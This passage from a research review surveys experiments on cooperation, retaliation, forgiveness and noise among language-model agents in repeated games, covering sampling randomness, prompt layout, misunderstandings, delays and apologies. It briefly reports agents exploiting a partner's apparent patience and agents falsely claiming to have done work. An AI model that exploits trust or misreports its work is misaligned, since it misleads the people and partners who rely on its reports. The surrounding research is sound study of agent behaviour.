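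Claude Sonnet 4 became less forgiving when given an extra round of history. If the partner had exploited it two rounds earlier and both had cooperated since, it defected in all 50 trials. Without errors, this history would never occur, because the model always retaliates immediately. In a game with errors, an intended retaliation could come out as cooperation, and the model would then defect in the next round, reopening a conflict that had apparently ended.

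### When models see more of the past

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied the number of past rounds in the prompt from 0 to 80. Two or three copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a stated 99 percent chance of another round. The researchers tested seven models with publicly available weights and had each write out its reasoning before choosing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation by OpenAI's small model GPT-OSS-20B fell steeply as it saw more of the past:

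| Past rounds visible | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 99.1% | 92.1% | 84.9% | 36.2% | 23.4% | 16.7% | 12.3% | 20.6% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, only one model's cooperation declined steeply. Mistral-7B's declined more mildly, from 96.9 percent with two past rounds visible to 85.3 percent with 80. The other five models cooperated at least 99.9 percent of the time whenever they could see any past rounds.

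Declines were more common in the other three games: a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, where players gain by naming a slightly lower price than their partner. Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as declining and ten as staying cooperative. The division is rough, since Mistral-7B counts as declining in the trust game even though its cooperation fell only from 37.8 to 34.8 percent between two and 80 visible rounds. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B counts as staying cooperative in the same game, although its cooperation fell to 90.2 percent with ten rounds visible, below the 95 percent that the classification requires.

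### Is a longer record a grudge?

Liu and colleagues argue that the decline begins when an accidental defection provokes retaliation, and that the record of both in the prompt then prevents trust from recovering. However, they did not inject any errors. The models' choices were partly random, so accidental defections could happen, but the overall cooperation rate does not show who defected first or how the partner responded. A longer record might also lead models to start more conflicts rather than forgive fewer defections. The study's word counts leave this possibility open. As the visible history grew, words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as frequent in the models' reasoning, while words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer.

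One test rules out prompt length as the cause. In the trust game, the researchers kept the prompt at 80 rounds but replaced the older ones with invented records of mutual cooperation. The last column shows cooperation when the prompt contained only two rounds, both real.

| Model | 80 real rounds | Last 40 real | Last 10 real | Last 2 real | Only 2 rounds shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5% | 10.6% | 46.0% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
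| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 31.6% | 65.8% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | 11.6% | 70.8% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 28.5% | 32.7% | 45.4% | 37.8% |

All five models cooperated more when shown 78 invented friendly rounds than when shown no earlier rounds. The replacement therefore not only removed old offences but also gave the models evidence that their partner was reliable, which would make a Bayesian player more willing to excuse a recent defection. The result doesn't show that a model would forgive a partner whose real record was poor.

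In the traveler's dilemma, with two real rounds in each case, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8 percent of the time after an invented record of pure cooperation and 3.1 percent after one that also contained defections. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout almost always cooperated after both records.

Another test paired two copies of the same model, one shown a record of two rounds and the other a record of 80. In the trust game, the copy with the short record cooperated more in all five models, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Both copies had played the same rounds, so this is better evidence that a long record makes a model less likely to resume cooperation. But the payoffs in this game depend on the player's role, and the copy with the short record was always the first player, which could explain part of the gap.

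The combinations that stayed cooperative are also hard to interpret, because a pair that always cooperates has no defections to forgive. Llama 3.3 70B, which appears in two of the studies, illustrates the problem. Its answers to Pal and colleagues matched grim trigger when the game had a 1 percent chance of ending after each round. Liu and colleagues ran long prisoner's dilemma games with the same chance of ending, and copies of the model cooperated almost without exception, provided they could see past rounds. The two results are compatible, since two grim-trigger players cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake.

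Qwen2.5-Coder-32B provides more direct evidence of recovery. In the three-player public goods game, it cooperated about 98 percent of the time when it could see three or more rounds, so the few defections did not set off a lasting collapse. In the second round of one game, a copy of the model kept contributing after seeing that another player had defected, reasoning that this could signal that cooperation was possible and good for everyone.

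### Why the results disagree

The next table compares the studies. The last two columns show how often a model cooperated after the partner exploited it (CD) and after it exploited the partner (DC).

| Study | Model | Rounds | Opponent | Horizon told | After CD | After DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | GPT-4 | 10 | Script that defects once | Exactly 10 rounds | 0% | 0% |
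| *Nicer Than Humans* | Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 | 100 | Random | "The long run" | Separate forgiveness index | – |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, first setting in the table above | GPT-4o mini | Up to 30 | Mostly fixed strategies | 10% chance of ending | 15.5% | 33.3% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 30 | Mostly fixed strategies | 10% chance of ending | 3.4% | 20.2% |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, last setting | Claude 3 Haiku | Up to 30 | Mostly language models | 10% chance of ending | 62.6% | 64.7% |
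| Pal and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 | Single answers | Described in the prompt | "Several rounds" | 0% | 0% to 100% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | Single answers | Described in the prompt | "Several rounds" | 26% | 98% |
| Liu and colleagues | Seven open models | Up to 500 | Copies of itself | 99% chance of continuing | Only overall cooperation | – |

Immediate retaliation is common across these models, but permanent retaliation is not. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from calling both "unforgiving". A model that retaliates once and then resumes cooperating would look strict by P(C|CD) and forgiving by P(C|DC). *Nicer Than Humans* adds a third measure, an index that compares the defections a player forgave with the times it kept defecting after the opponent resumed cooperating.

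The company that made a model explains less of the variation than the table might suggest. Claude 3 Haiku let 62.6 percent of defections pass and Claude Sonnet 4 let none pass, though both come from Anthropic. The two models also faced different tasks. Claude 3 Haiku saw up to 20 past moves, explained its choice and played mostly against other language models, while Claude Sonnet 4 saw one round and answered with a single letter.

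Comparisons within a study are safer, and in these, changing only the set-up can alter the result as much as changing the model. GPT-4o mini's P(C|CD) tripled when the model faced a different set of opponents. Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 26 percent to zero when the prompt stated a stopping probability, and rose to 76 percent when the prompt instead showed a cooperative earlier round.

Asking a model to reason in writing can matter just as much. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 6.9 percent of the time when it reasoned in writing and always when it answered directly. The effect isn't universal, because GPT-OSS-20B cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw a longer history, whether or not it reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, its average payoff fell from 195 points with two rounds visible to 117 with 80. Full cooperation would have earned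 200.

The newest models in these studies date from 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3 Haiku gave very different results, and GPT-5 returned to cooperation where GPT-4o did not, so the figures are a poor basis for predicting how a current model will respond to a defection.

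## Random sampling as a source of errors in language models

A language model can defect by accident even in a test without added errors, because the software that runs it usually picks each token partly at random. The model computes a score for every possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token.

### From scores to actions

Suppose a model has to answer with one letter, C or D, and gives them the scores z_C and z_D. If all other tokens are too unlikely to matter, it cooperates with probability

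P(C) = 1/(1 + exp(−(z_C − z_D)/temperature)).

The probability of choosing each letter depends only on the gap between the two scores, divided by the temperature. A low temperature therefore makes the higher-scoring letter more likely, and a high temperature brings the odds closer to even. The table shows how often a model defects even though cooperation has the higher score.

| Score gap | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.3 |
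|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.005% | Almost never |

Small error rates add up over a game. Two copies of a model make 20 choices in total over ten rounds. If the logit for cooperating is 3 higher than the logit for defecting as long as both have cooperated, the chance that at least one of them defects during the game is 62 percent at temperature 1 and 5 percent at temperature 0.5.

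Many programs also use a cut-off called top-p, which removes the least likely tokens before the draw. With a cut-off of 0.95, the software selects tokens from the most likely down until their combined probability reaches 95 percent. At a gap of 3 and temperature 1, cooperation alone has a probability of 95.3 percent, so the model would never defect. Two tests of one model at the same temperature can have different error rates if they use different cut-offs.

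### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

Repeated runs of a language model can differ even at temperature 0, when the software always takes the token with the highest score. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions affects the last digits. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results. A server that processes many users' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is.

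Rounding changes the answer only when two scores are almost tied, so a one-letter answer with a clear lead will nearly always repeat. A provider can also change which model a name refers to. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Two of the model names had no version date, so the provider could redirect them to a newer version.

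If a model reasons in writing before it chooses an action, most of the randomness in its choice comes from the reasoning. A text of several hundred tokens has many points where two or more tokens are almost equally likely, and sampling a different one can change the rest of the argument. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the final letter, which names the action, is almost certain.

Suppose that 95 percent of the texts a model might write conclude in favour of cooperation, and that the final letter matches the conclusion 99.9 percent of the time. The model then defects in 5.1 percent of runs, but the letter contradicts the reasoning in only about one in 54 defections. Someone who looked only at the probabilities of the final letter would greatly overestimate how predictable the model's play is.

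### Error or mixed strategy?

An implementation error is an action that contradicts the player's intention. A player can also act at random on purpose, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. For example, generous tit for tat with g = 1/3 forgives each defection with probability 1/3 and otherwise retaliates. A language model's answer is drawn at random whether the model is making an error or following a mixed strategy, so a single defection does not show which occurred.

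A plan that the model states before acting is useful evidence of whether a defection was an error. If the model writes that it will cooperate and then answers D, the defection is an error in the standard sense. If it gives reasons for choosing D, the defection looks more like a decision, even if a second run would have produced reasons for choosing C. But the reasoning a model writes does not always reflect what determines its answer.

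Researchers can also sample a model's response to the same history many times, as Pal and colleagues did with 50 trials per situation. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated after about a quarter of defections, which is far too often for these to be occasional slips. Rare events are harder to classify, because a model that slips in 2 percent of rounds and one that deliberately defects in 2 percent of rounds produce the same counts. Fifty trials can also miss slips, since a model with an error rate of 4.7 percent has a 9 percent chance of making no errors in 50 trials. All five models that Pal and colleagues tested cooperated in every trial after mutual cooperation, but they could still slip occasionally in a long game.

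Lowering the temperature reduces both errors and the randomness of a mixed strategy, so it does not separate the two. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model plays generous tit for tat and forgives a defection with probability g = 1/3, so the odds against forgiving are 2 to 1. Halving the temperature squares these odds to 4 to 1, and g falls to 1/5. At temperature 0 the model plays plain tit for tat. Accidental defections become rarer, but the model also forgives less often, which makes it harder to recover from those that remain. A researcher who lowers the temperature to get cleaner data may therefore be testing a different strategy.

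### How sampled slips differ from textbook errors

Standard models use the same error rate in every round, but a language model's error rate depends on the gap between its scores for cooperating and defecting. That gap depends on everything in the prompt, including the history of play. If the gap were 5 after a long run of cooperation and 1 shortly after a conflict, accidental defections at temperature 1 would rise from 0.7 to 27 percent. Errors would then be most common when the players were trying to restore cooperation.

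A slip also becomes part of the prompt for the next round. Unless the program saves the model's reasoning, nothing in the record shows that the defection was an accident, and the model may defect again. In Pal and colleagues' trials, GPT-4o always defected again after a round in which it alone had defected, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

Huynh and colleagues found that models also tended to repeat their own last move in complete games. Every model they tested cooperated more often after its partner had exploited it than after it had exploited its partner, whereas tit for tat does the opposite. The difference ranged from 5 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 84 for Qwen3 235B.

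However, much of Qwen's figure may not come from slips. The researchers told half of the agents that they were cooperative and half that they were selfish. Qwen cooperated 7 percent of the time as a "cooperative" agent and 80 percent as a "selfish" one, perhaps because the game's crime story made it unclear whether to cooperate with the partner or the interrogator. If every agent had cooperated at its group's constant rate, regardless of its own past moves, the same comparison would still show a difference of about 54 points.

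### Estimating an error rate from play

Huynh and colleagues also tried to measure the noise in the models' play. Two copies of a model played ten-round games at temperature 1, in five languages, with all payoffs multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The researchers compared each player's moves with those that four rules prescribe after the same history: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. The implied error rate is the share of moves that violated the closest rule.

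| Model | All games | Smallest payoffs | Largest payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 21.2% | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.7% | 17.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.8% | 4.8% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 7.4% | 2.7% | 11.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7.3% | 9.2% | 3.7% |

Every overall rate is higher than the 5 percent that Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues assumed when they trained a program to recognise strategies in noisy play (*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, 2025).

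These rates do not isolate accidents. The researchers warn that departures from a rule may also come from sensitivity to the prompt, reasoning about the last rounds or differences among agents. The list of rules is also short, so a player who followed generous tit for tat perfectly would seem to make an error whenever it forgave a defection.

Choosing the closest rule after seeing the moves has the opposite effect, making play look more orderly. A player who tossed a coin in every round would violate the closer of always cooperate and always defect in an average of 3.8 rounds out of ten. Including the other two rules would lower this average further. GPT-5.4 Nano's 2.1 violations are therefore more than half the number expected from random play.

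A low rate does not show that a model reciprocates reliably either. Qwen and Grok each made the same choice in all ten rounds about 60 percent of the time. Such play perfectly fits "always cooperate" or "always defect", neither of which involves reciprocating.

The last two columns are the best evidence against a fixed error rate. Multiplying all payoffs by the same number leaves the strategic problem unchanged, and the temperature was constant. Yet Qwen's rate was four times as high with the largest payoffs as with the smallest, while Grok's was less than half as high.

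### Unreadable answers recorded as defections

The test program can also introduce errors when it cannot recognise an action in a model's reply. In that case, Huynh and colleagues requested a new answer up to twice and recorded a defection if both retries failed. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, recorded a defection after one failed retry. If the model meant to cooperate, the recorded defection is an implementation error, and both players will see a move that neither chose.

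Huynh and colleagues point out that this rule can only lower the measured cooperation rate, so it cannot have produced the cooperation they report. That is less reassuring in a study of forgiveness, because one false defection can start a round of retaliation that makes both players look hostile. The errors also never restore cooperation, since they can only add defections.

The researchers' program flagged any batch of games in which more than 2 percent of decisions were substitutes of this kind. Even at 2 percent, a third of ten-round games between two models would contain at least one substitute. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the saved records show that all 40,000 decisions were readable at the first attempt. For the other five models, the researchers kept only the final decisions, so nobody can tell the models' defections from the program's. Saving every raw reply and marking each substituted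 move would prevent this.

### When the layout of the prompt changes the result

Random errors tend to average out over many runs, but the layout of a prompt can shift all runs in the same direction, and more repetitions do not remove that shift. Ye and colleagues had copies of four models play ten-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They used a temperature of 0.3 and 30 runs per condition. Each agent's instructions described a strategic player who maximises its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this description as prose, a bulleted list or a table.

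Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the prose version and 23.0 percent of the time with the bulleted list. The table shows the change in cooperation compared with prose, in percentage points.

| Model | Bulleted list | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

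A few months earlier, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had reported nearly the same contrast between prose and bullets, with 76 points for GPT-5.2 and about 1 for DeepSeek. Other changes mattered less for GPT-5.2. Rewording the description of the game shifted cooperation by up to 19 points, and presenting the history differently shifted it by up to 6.

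The three descriptions also differed slightly in wording, because the list and the table used the same four phrases and the prose joined them into sentences. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the list and the table gave very different results, so layout must have mattered. For Gemini, the list and the table gave almost the same result, so wording alone may explain why the prose result differed.

Individual runs also varied widely. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.2's drop is 62 to 88 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 points across the 30 pairs of runs. Nearly all the prose games were cooperative, so most of this variation must come from the games with the bulleted list, which differed greatly from one another even though they used the same prompt. Averages can be much more stable. When Huynh and colleagues repeated their games with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at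 four payoff levels, the average cooperation rate changed by 0.2 to 3.8 points.

Two versions of a model can also behave similarly with their own copies but differently with other players. The prose and table versions of GPT-5.2 were almost equally cooperative with their own copies, but their cooperation rates differed by an average of 59 percentage points against four fixed programs. Ye and colleagues found that the table version earned 2 points more per round than the prose version against a program that always cooperated. With these payoffs, the table version must have defected in almost every round and the prose version in almost none.

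In round 1, when neither game had any history, the table version therefore defected against the program but usually cooperated with its copy. The prompts for the two kinds of game probably differed in some other way, which would make this another effect of wording.

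## Misread messages, delays and apologies between language-model agents

In a game with two possible moves, a player can misread a move only by taking it for the other one. Agents that write to each other have much more room for perception errors, because they also have to work out what a sentence commits its writer to. One such error is what *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) calls an "undetected misunderstanding", in which the listener takes a different meaning from the one the speaker intended and neither notices.

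### How language adds errors

Promises are often ambiguous. If an agent writes that it will cooperate "as long as things stay calm", its partner cannot tell whether one act of retaliation would end the deal. Expressions of agreement can also mislead. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, had pairs of models discuss subjective questions and trained a classifier to detect agreement from the models' internal activity. In single conversations, this measure did not reliably match what the models said. Across many conversations, models that changed their stance expressed agreement before the internal measure shifted.

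A message can also depend on context that its reader lacks. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, had eight recent models carry out research and business projects, then examined the 480 replies the models sent to the person who had requested the work. A separate model, which saw only what that person had seen, judged 54 percent of the replies unusable. Most of these mentioned material the reader had never seen or used labels the agent had made up while working. The share of unusable replies ranged from 30 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82 percent for Claude Opus 5. The study concerned human readers, but another agent without access to the work would lack the same information.

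Agents that work for a long time often replace older parts of their record with summaries, and a summary can leave out a condition. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) sorted 1,049 errors that three OpenAI models made as meeting assistants. In 27 percent of them, the model turned ambiguous wording into a confident statement. In 13 percent, it presented a decision as more final than it was, and in 16 percent it attributed something to the wrong speaker. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often summaries contain errors.

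An agent that has to act before a reply arrives cannot tell whether the reply is late or the other agent has refused.

Even an accurate message can leave out information the recipient needs. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) describe two agents checking whether a customer received the right connector. One agent knows which of two types the customer wanted, and the other knows which type the customer received. If both types are equally likely and each agent reports only its estimate of the probability that the two match, both always report 50 percent and learn nothing from each other. In a larger version of this task, combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the facts gave it in all 60.

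A language model can misread a message even when the message is complete. When Chu and Shen sent Qwen3.5-27B a compressed table of 1,024 entries, it found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. With more room to reason, it found the right entry in all 25.

### Two accounts of one broken agreement

Suppose Ana and Ben each run a shop, and each has an agent that can share the shop's stock figures with the other every evening. Sharing counts as cooperation and withholding as defection. On Monday Ben's agent promises to send its figures each evening once Ana's have arrived. Ana's agent later condenses its record and keeps only "Ben's agent will send figures every evening". On Tuesday Ana's agent sends its figures, but they arrive after the deadline, and Ben's agent has already recorded that none came.

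| Evening | What happens | Account of Ana's agent | Account of Ben's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Ana's figures arrive late, so Ben's agent sends none | Ben's agent broke its promise | Ana's agent did not send its figures |
| Wednesday | Ana's agent retaliates by withholding its figures, so Ben's agent sends none | Ben's agent has broken its promise twice | Ana's agent has failed to send its figures twice |
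| Thursday | Both agents wait | Ben's agent should resume first | Ana's agent should resume first |

Neither agent lied, and until Wednesday each had kept the agreement as it had recorded it. The conflict would not have happened without both errors. If Ana's agent had remembered the condition, it could have guessed on Tuesday that its own figures had not arrived. If the figures had arrived on time, they would have met the condition, and forgetting it would have done no harm.

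Contrite tit for tat would not help, because neither agent thinks it is at fault. A generous agent could end the standoff by sending its figures anyway. Either agent could also ask whether Tuesday's figures had arrived, which would reveal the cause.

### Counting misunderstandings

Researchers have to record what the speaker meant and what the listener understood separately to count misunderstandings directly. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (2025) does this for people who talk about a route while looking at slightly different maps. They misunderstood 1.8 percent of all references to landmarks, but 12 percent of those involving one kind of mismatch between the maps. The low overall rate fits earlier findings that people constantly check whether they understand each other.

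The closest measurement for language-model agents comes from software development. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other, but neither could see the other's code. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent assigned both features.

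The researchers examined 50 failures. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other acted as if it had not. In 32 percent, an agent did not do what it had promised. In the remaining 26 percent, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed, for example because one ignored a direct question.

Both agents needed the combined program to work, so they had nothing to gain by breaking a promise. The broken promises therefore look more like implementation errors than deliberate defections, and the ignored explanations resemble perception errors. In one case, an agent reported that it had added a check, and its partner relied on this. The check was missing from the final program. In a repeated game, the partner could easily have taken that for cheating.

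Messages helped the agents avoid conflicting edits but did not significantly raise their success rate. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for the others. *AECP* (2026) proposes a communication protocol that checks agents' work against their recorded commitments, which could expose a false report before the partner builds on it.

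Misunderstandings matter less if agents correct them. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared debates in which groups of models reached the right answer with debates in which they reached a wrong one. Reasoning errors occurred in 35 percent of each kind, but failures to correct an error occurred in 37 percent of successful debates and 94 percent of failed ones. Part of this gap follows by definition, since a group that ends with the wrong answer has not corrected its mistake. The equal rates of reasoning errors are more informative, because they suggest that a mistake did not by itself decide the outcome.

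### Inverted moves in a group game

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed some agents' moves in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is rewarded only if enough players take part. In the main setting, five copies of a model spoke in turn, and each chose stag or hare. Stag earned 4 points if at least three agents chose it and nothing otherwise, while hare always earned 2. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.1 8B, in games of up to four rounds.

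A program secretly inverted every move by certain agents and had the model write a new justification to match, so the other agents saw what looked like a deliberate choice. The table compares how often the group would have succeeded with the moves the agents originally chose and how often it succeeded after the inversions.

| Agents with inverted moves | Success by original choices | Success by public actions |
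|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

The inversions themselves caused most of the collapse. If all five agents choose stag and the program inverts four of their choices, only one stag remains, and the group fails however well the agents understand each other. With four inversions, the group can succeed only if at least two of the inverted choices were originally hare.

The agents also reacted to the moves they saw. When the share of stag among earlier moves was 10 percentage points higher, an unaffected agent was about 5 points more likely to choose stag. Some agents had therefore already responded to inverted moves, so the 78 percent is not what the group would have achieved without interference. The main setting had no comparison group without inversion.

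If anything, the unaffected agents remained too trusting. With four inverted partners, they averaged 1.44 points per turn, although they could have earned 2 by always choosing hare.

The program changed the move itself as well as the report of it, so everyone saw the action that counted. These were therefore implementation errors, although Liu, Dalton and colleagues describe them as corrupted communication. A test of misreading would have to change the report and leave the action alone.

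The errors were also far more regular than ordinary noise, because they reversed every move by the same agents. In a smaller test with three of the models, the researchers replaced the affected moves with random ones. Groups then succeeded in 82 percent of first rounds, compared with 61 percent when the moves were reversed, but the difference had disappeared by the third round.

### Late replies

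A delay leaves the message intact but makes it harder to tell which action the partner is answering. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had two agents play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, choosing an action every second. Each change of action took effect and became visible to the partner only after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 and ran ten trials for each delay.

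Mutual cooperation was highest without a delay, fell substantially with delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Mutual defection hardly changed. Most of the difference came from periods in which only one agent defected.

Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the fall to slower retaliation, which made defection more tempting. At a 5-second delay, one agent noted that its partner had not retaliated, took this as a sign of "patience and willingness to maintain mutual cooperation", and then defected. The prompt had told both agents about the delay, so the agent could have expected a late response, but it mistook the delay for forgiveness.

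The researchers attribute the recovery at longer delays to slower exchanges of retaliation, which made long chains of retaliation rarer. A simple simulation reproduced the curve by combining tit for tat with a temptation to defect that grew with the delay.

However, the recovery may be partly due to the short trials. With a 20-second delay, an initial defection becomes visible at 20 seconds and the retaliation at 40. The response to that retaliation would appear only at 60 seconds, when the trial ends. A 5-second delay leaves time for 11 such steps. Longer trials might therefore show less recovery.

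The agents also had one fixed personality, which was highly agreeable, careless and anxious. The researchers observed that this agreeableness often led agents to cooperate again soon after a defection, so less agreeable agents might produce a different curve.

### Words, numbers and noise

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, compared several kinds of message in 26,880 games, each between two copies of GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and three related games, for one or ten rounds. The prompt told each agent to be cooperative or selfish. Before choosing a move, the agents exchanged ordinary sentences, ten numbers meant as a message, or ten numbers they had been told to pick at random. In other games, a program inserted random numbers, or the agents exchanged no messages.

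The kind of message affected cooperation so differently across models that none was generally best. In the last round of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o pairs with one cooperative and one selfish agent cooperated 53 percent of the time when the messages were sentences and 19 percent when they were numbers. Pairs of selfish DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated 18 percent of the time with sentences and 96 percent with numbers.

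Meaningless messages could also reduce cooperation. Two cooperative Mistral agents playing a single round cooperated 59 percent of the time when a program inserted random numbers, compared with 95 percent in the other conditions.

The researchers also tested whether the content of a number message influenced the receiver's choice. In one-round games, they found a statistically significant link in 21 of 60 combinations of model, game and personality when the sender meant the numbers as a message, in 23 of 57 when the sender was told to pick them at random, and in none of 53 when the program inserted them. The link was thus about as common for numbers the sender picked at random as for intended messages, possibly because the models' supposedly random numbers still had patterns.

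The study shows how irrelevant text affects agents' choices. It does not show how they cope with misread moves, because this noise did not hide or alter any actions. The ten-round prisoner's dilemma was also unusual because the prompt said that only the last round's penalty would count. Cooperation in that round therefore cannot show whether an agent is trying to protect a continuing relationship.

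Messages can make play steadier. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let four small open models send one sentence before each of ten rounds. Across four games, agents changed their action between rounds 18.9 percent of the time with messages and 63.8 percent without. Most of the drop came from two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, which switched almost every round without messages. Payoffs also rose with messages. Steadier play doesn't necessarily mean that agents recover from errors, though, because a player who never forgives an accidental defection also stops changing its action.

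In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. Those who played the model cooperated in 49 percent of rounds without chat, 84 percent after one conversation at the start, and 85 percent when they could chat before every round. Most of the gain came from the first conversation, and players had little to repair in later ones because the model rarely defected first and both sides saw every action correctly. After a participant did defect, GPT-5.2 retaliated for longer than people did.

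### Apologies and compensation

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested apologies between two copies of the same model (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Mistral Large 3). The prompt described how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and gave a reason. After seeing each other's messages, both agents chose their next move, which ended the trial.

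The researchers supplied these histories, so the agents were apologising for rounds they had not played. The prompt also told an agent that it had chosen to defect. So none of the trials tested whether an agent can explain a real accident, or whether its partner would believe the explanation.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time after defecting and rarely otherwise. Claude's apologies depended partly on earlier ones. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised in about 70 percent of trials if both agents had apologised in the previous round, and in 23 percent if Claude alone had. When shown only the last round, Mistral apologised even after its partner had exploited it, in all 30 trials. Both agents then defected every time.

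In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. The table shows what happened after one agent defected against a cooperator and then apologised. The second and third columns come from the first experiment, and the last two come from the second.

| Model | Apologising agent cooperates | Exploited partner cooperates | Apologies with compensation | Both cooperate after compensation |
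|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising, but their partners often defected. The apologies may still have worked, since contrite tit for tat also allows one retaliation before cooperation resumes. Each trial ended after one move, so the experiment did not test whether the agents would have resumed cooperating.

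After exploiting its partner, Claude cooperated 73 percent of the time if it had apologised and 41 percent if it had not. The apology may not have caused the difference, since an agent already inclined to cooperate may also be more likely to apologise. Mistral showed the reverse pattern after mutual defection, cooperating 49 percent of the time after an apology and 94 percent without one.

Compensation seemed to increase cooperation for Gemini. Both agents cooperated in all eight trials with a payment. In the 22 trials with only an apology, the apologising agent always cooperated, but its partner defected in 18. The agents chose whether to pay, however, so something else about those trials may explain the difference. For Claude, both agents cooperated more often without a payment (9 of 16 trials) than with one (3 of 14). The payments were also largely symbolic, since they changed the penalties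 shown in the next prompt but not later payoffs.

Some of the mismatch between what agents said and what they did came from confusion about which option was cooperative. Option A meant defection, but Claude sometimes recommended that both agents choose it as a way to cooperate. After being exploited in the second experiment, Mistral said it wanted to rebuild trust and encouraged both agents to choose option A. It then chose that option in all 30 trials, while its partner chose the cooperative option B in 21 of them. Mistral did what it had recommended, but its choices would have looked like betrayal to a partner that trusted its talk of cooperation.

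In one exchange between two copies of Claude, one agent proposed that both choose option B. The other proposed option A and promised to cooperate. Each then chose the option the other had suggested, so one defected and the other cooperated.

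## Adding controlled noise to tests of language models

Most of the language model experiments described so far had no errors, or had errors that the researchers did not control. A researcher can add errors deliberately by running the game through a program that changes some moves, or some reports of those moves. What the test measures depends on which moves or reports the program changes and what the agents know about the changes.

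### Choosing what goes wrong

Suppose a language-model agent plays against a scripted tit-for-tat partner, and both cooperate for nine rounds. The table shows four errors that the program could introduce in round 10.

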